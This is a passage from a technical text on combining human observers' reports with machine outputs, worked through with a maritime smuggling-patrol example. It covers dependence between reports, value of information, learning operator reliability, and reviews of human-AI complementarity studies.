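The simplest precaution is to save the observer's answer before showing them the radar cue or a colleague's report. The system can then combine the first answer with the machine's output and store any revision separately. Keeping both answers also provides the data needed to measure how much advice changes each person's answer.

The observer needs a few extra seconds to answer, which may be too long if the vessel is about to disappear behind an island. People may also defend a first answer because they have committed to it.

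Revised answers need their own error rates. Suppose that after seeing the radar cue, the observer changes 30% of their "no" answers to "yes" when the vessel is a smuggler and 10% when it is honest. This change then occurs for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of smugglers and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of honest vessels. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so a "yes" that began as a "no" is slight evidence against smuggling. A system that stored only the final answer would treat it like any other "yes".

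### Hiding the machine's output

Hiding the machine's output for the whole task gives better protection, because people can't revise their answers to match a number they never see. The drawback is smaller in a fusion system than in ordinary advice, because the software still has the machine's information and can combine it with the person's report. Kong and colleagues recommend withholding advice only if the machine is weak and overlap is high, but they are considering a person who makes the final decision and would lose the machine's information.

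Even if the machine's output is hidden from the observer, the patrol reveals a radar cue if it asks only about vessels that have one. Asking about other vessels too would fix this, but it takes up the observer's time. The observer also can't spot obvious machine errors without seeing the output, such as a radar track that belongs to a different boat, so someone else must check for them.

### Tracking where information came from

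Source tracking means storing each report with the evidence behind it. Each original observation gets an identifier, and every later summary lists the identifiers of the observations it used. If two officers cite the same informant's message, the software can detect that they share a source and calculate their joint ratio as 3.8 instead of 8.1.

This works well for documents but badly for conversations. An officer may not know that two informants are cousins who spoke that morning, and an agency may refuse to reveal a source's identity. Using codes to protect identities helps only if agencies use the same code for the same person.

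People also cannot reliably report what influenced them. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that participants said they relied more on an AI system when it explained its recommendations in more detail, but their decisions showed no such increase. The system should therefore log which screens the observer opened and when, instead of relying on a box marked "I did not use the machine's answer". The log would still show only what information was available to the observer, not how much it affected them.

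### Modelling the dependence

If the patrol has enough searched vessels, it can measure the two observers' answers as pairs. With the half-copying observer, the rates would be:

| First and second answers | Share of smugglers | Share of honest vessels | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 |
| One yes, one no | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| No, no | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

This keeps any new information from the second observer. Both observers would wrongly flag about 12 of 100 honest vessels, compared with four if their reports were independent, so a moderate-sized archive could reveal the dependence.

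The data needed to estimate the dependence between observers' reports grows quickly with the number of observers. Five observers answering yes or no can give 32 combinations of answers for each true state, and many will be too rare to estimate. Dependence also changes with circumstances. Two observers may work separately in calm weather but share a pair of binoculars in a storm, and a model fitted to calm weather would then produce overconfident estimates.

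### Conservative fusion rules

When the designer doesn't know how much two reports overlap, the system can limit their combined effect by raising each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. With powers of one-half, two "yes" reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 give 4^0.5 × 4^0.5 = 4, and the patrol's probability is 0.80. Engineers use a related method, covariance intersection, to combine position estimates when they don't know how the errors are correlated.

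The result of 0.80 is exactly right if the second observer always copies. If the observers are independent, it is much too low, and it would still be 0.80 if ten independent observers all said "yes". A lower probability is not always safer, because a patrol that boards only at 0.9 or above would let this vessel go, although two independent reports should have raised the probability to 0.94. The rule is best used as a temporary measure for reports with no record of their origin, and the screen should show the range from 0.80 to 0.94 beside the conservative figure.

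### An independent reader or an informed one

Keeping people independent can make their reports less accurate, because background information can help them see more. Suppose the radar shows that a vessel stopped beside another boat. If the observer knows this, they can point their binoculars at the right side of the deck, and among vessels with this radar cue their hit rate rises to 0.9 and their false-alarm rate falls to 0.15. A "yes" now has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability to 0.86, compared with 0.80 for an observer who did not know about the cue.

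The same information might persuade the observer without helping them see anything new. Suppose they change a quarter of their "no" answers to "yes" because the radar looks suspicious. Their hit rate rises to 0.85 and their false-alarm rate to 0.4. A "yes" now has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, and the probability is 0.68.

In both cases the observer's report depends on the radar, and the system can handle this dependence correctly if the designer measures the observer's error rates with the cue on the screen. The designer should not use rates measured from an observer working alone for one who has seen the cue. Until the patrol has rates for observers who have seen the cue, it should feed only independent reports into the calculation.

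If two people are available, one can report without seeing the machine's output while the other reads the whole file and looks for errors. The second person's approval of the machine's recommendation should not count as new evidence. But if they notice something on the deck that nobody has reported, that observation should go into the system with its own source and error rates.

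## Deciding when to ask a person, and learning their reliability during operation

The patrol's observer can watch only one vessel at a time, so the system needs a rule for choosing which vessels to ask about. The usual basis for the rule is the value of information, which is the expected gain in the decision from asking a source, before the cost of asking is subtracted:

value of information = expected payoff of the best decision after hearing the answer − expected payoff of the best decision without it

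Suppose the patrol must either board a vessel or let it go. A right decision (boarding a smuggler or letting an honest vessel go) scores +1, and a wrong one scores −1. After the radar cue the probability of smuggling is 0.5, so both choices have an expected score of 0. If the patrol asks the observer and follows the answer, it will be right 80% of the time, so asking raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

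Now suppose other evidence has raised the probability to 0.9. Boarding has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A "yes" from the observer would raise the probability to 0.97 and a "no" would lower it to 0.69, so the patrol would board either way. The observer is as accurate as before, but asking has no value because neither answer changes the decision.

| Machine's probability | Payoff without asking | Payoff with the observer | Value of information |
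|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the observer is worth asking only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Asking before the radar cue, at the prior of 0.2, would not have helped, because a "yes" would only have raised the probability to 0.5, where boarding is no better than letting the vessel go.

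The range depends on the payoffs. If boarding an honest vessel scores −9 instead of −1, the patrol should board only when the probability exceeds 0.83. At 0.9, a "no" would now stop the boarding, and asking the same observer is worth 0.44.

Valuing one question at a time can also miss the benefit of asking several. With a probability of 0.9 and the original payoffs, one "no" doesn't change the decision, so asking either of two independent observers alone is worth nothing. If both said "no", the probability would fall to 0.36, enough to change the decision, so asking both is worth about 0.06.

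All these figures assume the system knows the observer's error rates. Suppose it believes they are 0.8 and 0.2, but the observer is guessing. At a probability of 0.7, the system would ask, follow the answer and be right half the time, reducing the expected payoff from 0.4 to 0. A system that decides when to ask therefore also needs to learn how good the answers are.

### A system that learns about its operator

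Muesing (2019) tried both to decide when to ask a person and to learn their reliability during operation in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, a master's thesis supervised by Nisar Ahmed at the University of Colorado. The task is to classify moving targets into five types. Each target produces 100 frames of noisy signal intensity. A hidden Markov model, which represents a target as passing through unseen stages such as take-off, uses the signal to calculate the probability of each type.

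The operator can make positive reports ("this is type 2") or negative ones ("this is not type 4"), and can make several about the same target. Each report therefore falls into one of four classes:

- True positive: the operator names the correct type.
- False positive: the operator names a wrong type.
- True negative: the operator rules out a wrong type.
- False negative: the operator rules out the correct type.

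The system starts with a Dirichlet prior on how often the operator makes each kind of report. The method for short records described earlier added one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to an observer's record. A Dirichlet prior extends this to any number of categories, and the imaginary counts need not be equal. Muesing started with 5 true positives, 2 false positives, 0.5 false negatives and 8 true negatives, so the expected share of false positives was 2/15.5, or 13%. If three of the operator's next ten reports were known to be false positives, that share would rise to 5/25.5, or 20%.

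Those counts apply to the first report on each target. People often repeat themselves, so the system treats every later report as dependent on the one before it. It keeps a table of 16 probabilities, one for each pair of classes, such as a true negative followed by another true negative. If an operator tends to repeat "not type 4", the system can learn that the second report adds little.

A full table, with a separate entry for every report, previous report and true type, would have 500 probabilities for five target types and 4,000 for ten. The 16-entry table stays the same size however many types there are. It loses information about which types an operator confuses, but in the simulations it was as accurate as the full table. With the best operator, it took 188 seconds of computing for 100 targets, compared with 882 for the full table.

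### Learning without knowing the right answer

Counting errors would be easy if someone revealed each target's type afterwards. This system never finds out, so it must estimate the type and the operator's error rates together. It uses Gibbs sampling, a method that alternates between the unknowns:

1. Draw a possible type for the target, using the hidden Markov model's probabilities, the operator's reports and the current guess at the error rates.
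2. Treat that type as true, classify each report as right or wrong, and draw new error rates from the updated Dirichlet distributions.
3. Go back to the first step with the new error rates.

After each new report, the system draws 5,000 samples, discards the first 1,000 and keeps every fifth one after that, which leaves 800. If the target is type 2 in 600 of the 800, the probability of type 2 is 0.75. The system accepts a type when its probability reaches 0.9.

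In the patrol example, suppose a vessel has a 0.5 probability of being a smuggler before the observer says "yes". In about 80% of the samples the vessel is a smuggler and the report counts as a hit, and in the other 20% it is not and the report counts as a false alarm. On average, the observer's record gains 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm.

After finishing with a target, the system summarises the sampled error rates as new Dirichlet distributions and uses them as the prior for the next target. It doesn't revise its results for earlier targets, even if it later infers that the operator was unreliable.

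### When the system hands over a target

At each frame, the system compares the expected payoff of continuing alone with that of handing the target to the operator. A correct identification scores +1 and a wrong one −1. To estimate the payoffs, the system simulates 100 identifications by the automation and 100 by an operator with the error rates learned so far. It hands over the target if the operator does 45% better in the simulations. The automation then stops processing the signal while the operator reports.

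Muesing chose 45% so that the system would ask for help fairly often without handing over every target at once. The designers of a working system would have to base the figure on the value of the operator's time. If the patrol set the penalty for asking a question at 0.45 on its payoff scale, it would ask the observer only when the probability was between about 0.43 and 0.57.

### Results with simulated operators

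The automation alone identified 81% of 3,000 simulated targets correctly. It was much worse on two of the five types, at 63% for type 1 and 58% for type 3. Muesing then added four operators, from expert to novice, and ran each for 30 sequences of 100 targets.

All four operators were simulated. No person took part in the tests.

| Simulated operator | Correct reports | Accuracy of the combination | Average hand-over frame, type 1 | Average hand-over frame, other types |
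|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 92.2% | 90% | 32 | 50–55 |
| Second | 80.2% | 83% | 55 | 72–79 |
| Third | 75.8% | about 80% | 67 | 85–90 |
| Novice | 71.6% | just under 80% | 73 | 89–96 |

The system learned to query the weaker operators later and seldom queried the novice. The novice's reports did some damage at the start, because the prior overestimated the novice's reliability and the system gave too much weight to several bad reports before it adjusted. With ten target types, the automation's accuracy fell to 69%, and the expert's reports raised it to 85%.

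A version that treated every report as independent received the same reports but did worse with the expert than the automation did alone. It counted the expert's repetitions as new evidence and became overconfident.

Muesing generated the operators' reports in that comparison from the same model of dependence that the better version assumes, so the result shows only that the method can recover an operator's habits if those habits have the expected form. A real operator might instead remember a report from five targets ago, or become stubborn only after a mistake.

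An operator's percentage of correct reports also can't be compared directly with the machine's percentage of correct identifications, because ruling out a type is easier than identifying one. With five equally common types, someone who ruled out a type at random would be right 80% of the time. Muesing makes this comparison in describing the second operator as equal to the automation, since both are right about 80% of the time. A designer also should not adopt the thesis's suggestion that operators stop being useful at about 75%, because that figure depends on how many of their reports are negative.

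### Learning from sketches

*Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (Seo and Kia, 2023) addresses a different problem, finding the exact position of a target whose identity is already known. Drones measure their distance to the target, and operators watching the video draw a loop around it. The system represents the area as 400 points and uses each sketch to update its estimates of both the target's position and the operator's reliability.

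In 100 simulated runs with three drones and two operators, the operators' sketches reduced the typical position error only slightly, from 0.390 to 0.375 metres, when the drones' detectors worked 80% of the time. The sketches helped more when the drones lost the target seven times for two to four seconds each, reducing the error from 0.647 to 0.480 metres. This fits the idea of value of information, because a person's input adds most when the machine has little information. The simulation was a proof of concept in which operators drew with a stylus, and Seo and Kia report no study with participants.

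This measure of reliability can fall even when an operator's sketches are correct. If a correct sketch encloses 20 points, the formula counts roughly one success and 19 failures, because the target can be at only one of the points. An operator who starts at 0.5 and draws ten correct sketches would end with a reliability of about 0.35 if each sketch enclosed four points, and 0.10 if each enclosed 20. In the simulation, the operator who drew large sketches did lose reliability despite being right.

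Seo and Kia regard this as a sensible result, since a small correct sketch is more informative. But an operator may draw a large sketch because they are uncertain, and the system should not treat that as an error. The published formula also makes a point inside the sketch r/(1 − r) times as likely as a point outside it, where r is the reliability, so when r is below 0.5, a sketch counts as evidence that the target is outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the improvements they report, so a designer should test the formula on targets with known positions before using it. A safer design would record how often an operator's sketches contain the target separately from their size.

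### Planners that choose their own questions

A robot searching for a target must decide where to go and what to ask. Many researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a planner tracks probabilities for what it cannot observe directly and looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. Because the planner looks several steps ahead, it can choose a question that is useful only when combined with later ones.

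Early planners of this kind assumed that people always answered and were always right. According to *HARPS*, later versions allowed for people who were unavailable, and in 2011 Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey added a way to estimate each person's accuracy and availability. For intruder search, *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* instead used estimators trained to predict the value of asking a person. Muesing objects that this method needs known error rates and a lot of training data, and performs poorly if the problem changes.

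*HARPS* tested its planner with 36 people. A simulated drone had 15 minutes to catch a target that moved by road or on foot. The participant could watch seven cameras and sketch landmarks on a map, and the drone could then ask questions such as "Is the target north of the farm?" The planner gained 100 points for catching the target and lost 1 for each question. Every participant tried three ways of communicating.

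| How the person communicated | Drone caught the target |
|---|---|
| Answered questions only | 77.8% |
| Volunteered reports only | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |
| No person | 47.5% |

(The last figure comes from 40 runs. The paper's own table gives 45.5%, which is impossible with 40 runs.)

People clearly helped, but answering the planner's questions was the least effective way to help. One likely reason is that a planner can calculate a value only for the questions built into it. A person who has just seen the target on a camera can report its location without waiting for a question about the farm. Participants also answered only 57% of the questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing them. The patrol should therefore let its observer volunteer reports, even about vessels for which the calculated value of asking is zero.

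The planner assumed a fixed accuracy rate instead of learning each person's, and treated wrong answers as random. One participant knowingly gave a false location to steer the drone away from a town where it kept searching, and the drone later caught the target. Another participant's first report was wrong but drew the drone in the right direction. A single accuracy rate describes neither case well. In simulations, the planner did slightly better when it underestimated a person's accuracy than when it overestimated it.

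*HARPS* tested real people but held their assumed reliability fixed. The systems built by Muesing and by Seo and Kia learn reliability, but they were not tested on participants. A more cautious option is to measure the person's errors before the operation starts. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* does this, using calibration data to build its model of the human sensor. But error rates measured in advance can go out of date, so the patrol would still need to check them.

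### Scoring people against the machine's own labels

When nobody knows the truth, how often an observer agrees with the machine is a poor measure of their reliability. Suppose the machine is right about 80% of vessels and an independent observer is right about 90%. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of vessels, so a score based on agreement will underrate the observer. A second observer who copies the machine's answer from the screen will agree every time and get a perfect score, although their reports add no information.

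This could easily happen with real operators in Muesing's system, because the proposed interface shows the automation's current probabilities just above the panel where the operator enters reports. The simulated operators had no screen, so the tests could not reveal the problem.

Scoring a report against the fused probability creates another problem, because the report has already influenced that probability. Suppose the system believes that an observer has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, but the observer is guessing and says "yes" half the time. Each vessel's probability is 0.5 before the report. Each "yes" then adds 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm, and each "no" adds 0.2 of a miss and 0.8 of a correct "no", so the estimated rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If the system adds these fractions to its counts as though they were observed outcomes, it becomes more certain of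 the wrong rates with every guess. Seo and Kia's update is open to this error, since it scores each sketch against a position estimate that already includes that sketch.

Mixing in test cases with known answers provides a check on the rates the system has inferred. An analyst who watches video can be given recordings of vessels that the patrol later searched. An observer on deck needs a more elaborate test, such as a cooperating boat that stages a transfer of crates. The tests should look like ordinary requests, and the machine's output should be hidden or shown just as it is in normal work. The system should keep the rates from these tests separate from the inferred rates. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, it should use the tested rates and stop learning from its own labels.

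Tests take up the observer's time. If one request in 20 is a test, the patrol must answer 2,000 requests to complete 100 tests. An accuracy rate of 80% estimated from those 100 tests will typically be off by about four percentage points.

### Fatigue and drift

An estimate based on a large record changes slowly, which is a disadvantage if the person's reliability changes. Suppose an observer has detected 800 of 1,000 smugglers, and then their hit rate drops to 0.6. After another 100 smugglers, the estimate will still be about 0.78 (860 hits in 1,100). Seo and Kia want their system to follow changes in reliability, but they prove that its uncertainty about an operator shrinks towards zero as sketches accumulate, so it will react less and less to new evidence. Muesing's simulated operators kept the same reliability throughout, so those tests provide no evidence about drift.

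One remedy is to give older cases less weight. If the system multiplies all its earlier counts by 0.98 before adding each new case, the estimated hit rate after those 100 smugglers will be about 0.63. However, this also makes the estimate vary more at random. With a factor of 0.98, it will typically be off by about four percentage points even if the observer doesn't change.

Fading works for changes over months but is too slow for fatigue, because an observer may tire after seeing only a few vessels. The patrol should record how long the observer has been on watch and put comparable test cases near the beginning and end of the watch. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1 when the observer is fresh and 0.7 and 0.3 when they are tired, a "yes" after the radar cue gives a probability of 0.90 early in the watch and only 0.70 later. Using the average rates of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 0.80 throughout, which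 is too low early in the watch and too high later.

### Too few cases with known truth

Rare errors are hard to learn about even with many reports. Muesing's expert almost never ruled out the correct type, so after 100 targets the system was still very uncertain about what the expert tended to say after such a mistake. A designer can check for this by displaying the number of known outcomes used to estimate each rate and a range of plausible values. The system should then recalculate the value of information at both ends of the range. If asking is worthwhile at only one end, the patrol needs more test cases before it relies on the rule.

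A run of early mistakes can make a system permanently stop asking a reliable observer. An observer who is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of getting no more than five of the first ten cases right. A system that started with a uniform prior would then estimate their accuracy at 50% or less. At 50%, the estimated value of asking is zero, so the system would stop asking and never collect the evidence that could correct the estimate. The same would happen to a novice who performed badly at first and then improved. To prevent this, the patrol should send every observer a small number of test cases, however poor their record.

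### Asking only about hard cases

A system that uses value of information to choose its questions asks about cases where its own estimate is uncertain. These cases may also be hard for people, because darkness and distance affect both cameras and eyes. Suppose the observer is right about 90% of clear vessels and 65% of unclear ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If the system asks only about unclear vessels, it will record an accuracy of 65%, although the observer's overall accuracy is 77.5%.

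The 65% figure is right for the next unclear vessel, but using it elsewhere causes errors. If the observer volunteers a "yes" on a clear vessel after the radar cue, the system will calculate a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.90. A manager who uses it to compare this observer with a colleague who received easier cases will also reach the wrong conclusion.

Muesing's system handed over the two target types that were hardest for the automation before the others, so a similar bias would probably arise with real operators. The results could not show this bias because the simulated operators' error rates did not depend on target type.

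The patrol can check for it by also asking about a random sample of the vessels it would normally skip. Suppose there are 100 unclear vessels and 100 clear ones, and the patrol asks about all the unclear vessels and a random ten of the clear ones. The observer identifies 65 of the unclear vessels and nine of the clear ones correctly, or 67% of the 110 answers. To estimate overall accuracy, the patrol should count each sampled clear vessel ten times, because it represents ten vessels, which gives (65 + 90)/200 = 77.5%. To weight individual reports, it should keep the accuracy rates for clear and unclear vessels separate and store the viewing conditions and the machine's probability with every answer. The test cases need the same mixture of clear and unclear vessels, since an observer who passes only easy tests may still be unreliable on the cases the system asks about most.

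## Testing whether the combination beats the person and the machine

An observer with well-measured error rates may still add nothing to a machine that already picks up the same signs. To find out, the patrol has to compare the combination with the observer alone and the machine alone on the same vessels.

### The comparisons to run

Suppose the radar cue appears for 80% of smugglers and 20% of honest vessels, so the radar is exactly as accurate as the observer. One vessel in five is smuggling, and the two sources make independent errors. The expected Brier scores (lower is better) are:

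| What the patrol scores | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate only (0.2 for every vessel) | 0.160 |
| Radar alone | 0.118 |
| Observer alone | 0.118 |
| Combination | 0.085 |
| Combination with the observer's reports removed | 0.118 |
| Combination with the observer's reports shuffled | 0.152 |

In this example, removing the reports gives the same score as the radar alone because nothing else differs. In a real project, the new software may also correct the radar's calibration or use better maps. If the patrol compared the new software only with the old radar system, it would credit the observer with those improvements, so it should also run the new software without the observer's reports.

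Shuffling gives each vessel a report that the observer made about another vessel, while keeping the total number of "yes" and "no" answers the same. This reveals gains that don't depend on the observer telling vessels apart. Suppose the radar software gives each vessel in a group a 0.5 probability of smuggling when only one in five is smuggling. If an observer says "no" to all of them and the software lowers each probability to 0.2, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. Shuffling doesn't change that score because every report is the same, and the patrol could get the same gain by recalibrating the radar software.

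The patrol must set the weights using one group of vessels and score every version on another. It should also use the first group to decide which single source is better. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, the one that happens to do better on a test of 100 vessels will score about 82% on average. Comparing the combination with that score would put it at a disadvantage of about two percentage points.

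### Beating the person is the easier test

When a machine is more accurate than a person, the person can improve just by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why the person should take part, legal and ethical reasons aside. We can credit the person's judgement with improving accuracy only if the combination also beats the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI system's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the combination beat the person but not the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, the combination beat both, scoring 90% against 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

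Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it.

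In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The results therefore mostly measure how well people combine a machine's answer with their own. In a fusion system, software combines the answers, so the average loss of 0.23 is only weak evidence against fusion systems. It is good evidence against showing the observer the radar's answer and assuming that their report will then combine the strengths of both.

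An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the combination beats both. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

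### When a less accurate person still adds information

Counting correct decisions can hide useful information. Suppose a machine is right about 90% of vessels, an independent observer is right about 80%, and half the vessels are smuggling. Software that picks the more likely answer will use the machine's answer whenever the two disagree, so it will be right 90% of the time with or without the observer. Adding the observer still improves the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.075, because the software gives its answer a higher probability when the sources agree and a lower one when they disagree. If the patrol boards only at high probabilities, the difference in probability can change its decision, as in the earlier value-of-information example.

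Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked when a person is a better partner for a machine than a second machine would be. Their model gives each source a strength, which is how far its score for the right label stands above its scores for wrong labels, relative to the noise. If the person has strength h, the machine has strength m, and their scores have correlation ρ, then, with equal noise:

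strength of a person and a machine = √[(h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)]

strength of two equal machines = m × √[2 / (1 + ρ′)]

Here ρ′ is the correlation between the two machines. The formula for two people has the same form. Steyvers and his co-authors call a person and a machine complementary if together they are stronger than both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

Their data came from people and five image classifiers sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories, and Nalisnick and colleagues later reused some of it. The correlation between scores was about 0.33 for a person and a machine, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With those values, a person needs about 72% of the machine's strength to be a better partner than a second machine. If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the machine's, 41% would be enough.

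By the same formulas, adding a person of strength 1 to a machine of strength 2 raises the total only to 2.03. A person of strength 1.5 raises it to 2.19, slightly more than the 2.16 that a second machine would give. These figures assume an optimal combination based on known strengths and correlations. The classifiers are old, so a designer using a modern one would have to measure the correlations again.

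### A 2026 test on nine sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a more varied set of 1,886 questions, drawn from nine existing datasets that covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 members of the public answered them, with three to five people per question. The AI, a small 2025 model called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times.

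The researchers left one set of questions out of the main test because the AI already got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence ratings and choose rules for when to trust people over the AI, and the other 952 for scoring.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 43.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
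| Best combination | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that a test of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small. The 69.3% is also the best result from three rules, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Those questions were hard to identify because the rules relied on confidence, and the AI's confidence was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right. The combined system used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

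The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had got wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

These results cover only members of the public and one small model. An analyst who knows the smuggling routes might do much better than someone answering graduate-level physics questions, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

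### Who is right when the two disagree

If the final answer always matches the person and the machine when they agree, only disagreements can make the combination better or worse than either of them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into an exact condition. The combination beats both sources if and only if two things are true:

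- When the final answer follows the person against the machine, the person is right more often than not.
- When the final answer follows the machine against the person, the machine is right more often than not.

They applied the condition to seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer (simulated in some studies) and then made a final diagnosis. The last two columns below come from their published counts.

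| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctor kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Doctor changed a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
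| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The doctors did better with the AI's help than without it in all seven studies, but they did better than the AI alone in only three. Those were the only three in which the unaided doctors were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors found the same pattern in 2024.

Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a much better AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't support this very well. In the four studies where the combination lost to the AI, doctors kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The combination lost because doctors also kept most of their wrong answers. When reading the heart traces, for example, doctors rightly overruled the AI in 71 of 840 decisions and wrongly overruled it in 102.

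Fusion software can avoid this mistake because it doesn't give extra weight to a first answer. But to be right more often than the better source, it still needs information about the individual case, such as whether the observer could see the deck.

### When nobody knows how good the new source is

A designer often has to decide whether to use a source before seeing many outcomes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, modelled a person who knows how good their own estimates are but not how good an AI system's are. They asked when the person can use the AI's estimates and be certain, on average, of doing better than without them. In their basic model, this is possible only if:

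shared error < lowest plausible link between the AI and the truth × share of the person's variation that is noise

"Shared error" is the covariance between the two sources' errors, and "link" is the covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If the link is at least 0.4 and half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the shared error must be below 0.2. If only a tenth is noise, the limit falls to 0.04. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive link is enough.

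Their test compares the combination only with the person. The same mathematics works with the roles of person and machine swapped, which is closer to the patrol's situation because it knows its radar well and is unsure of a new observer. The better the radar, the less error the observer can share with it before the patrol loses the guarantee.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 7,383 forecasts from ForecastBench, which gives people and AI systems the same questions about future events, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the AI to argue against the usual view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively. Even then, combining the sources on ForecastBench only reduced the mean squared error from 0.154, for the corrected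 human forecasts alone, to 0.153.

The 0.96 may be unreliable. Before correction, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.25. This suggests a problem with the data or the scoring. A wrongly recorded outcome, for example, would give both sources the same error.

Even with perfect data, the errors of two cautious forecasters tend to be correlated, because both forecasts are too low if an event happens and too high if it doesn't. Suppose half of all vessels are smuggling, and the radar and the observer each state 0.8 or 0.2 and are right 80% of the time. Even if each source's mistakes are independent of the other's, their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.64. Yet combining the two forecasts improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. The patrol should therefore measure shared errors separately for smugglers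 and honest vessels, as it would to check for double counting.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

Forecasting is the closest well-tested task to intelligence judgement, because people have to weigh incomplete evidence and the outcome later becomes known. After running tournaments for human forecasters, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to see whether machines could improve on the human forecasts.

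*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). In 2019, SAGE produced forecasts on 398 questions over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned 547 online workers to see historical data, the data with a statistical model's forecast, or the data and forecast with the option to adjust the model. A control group of 538 other people used a separate platform with no charts or models.

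SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best control method, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Seeing the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, and people rarely used the tools for adjusting the model.

The researchers then worked out where the gain came from:

1. Applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group's answers would have produced 31% of it.
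2. Adding the SAGE participants' forecasts brought the total to 97%.
3. Adding the machine forecasts directly supplied the last 3%.

This is why a test needs versions with each part removed. The machine forecasts that the software added contributed almost nothing at that stage, but the headline scores alone would not show this. The middle step is harder to interpret because it roughly doubled the number of forecasters, and many of the new ones had seen the model's forecasts, so it mixes the value of extra people with the value of machine advice. The main comparison was also with people, which is the easier test.

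### AI systems against skilled forecasters

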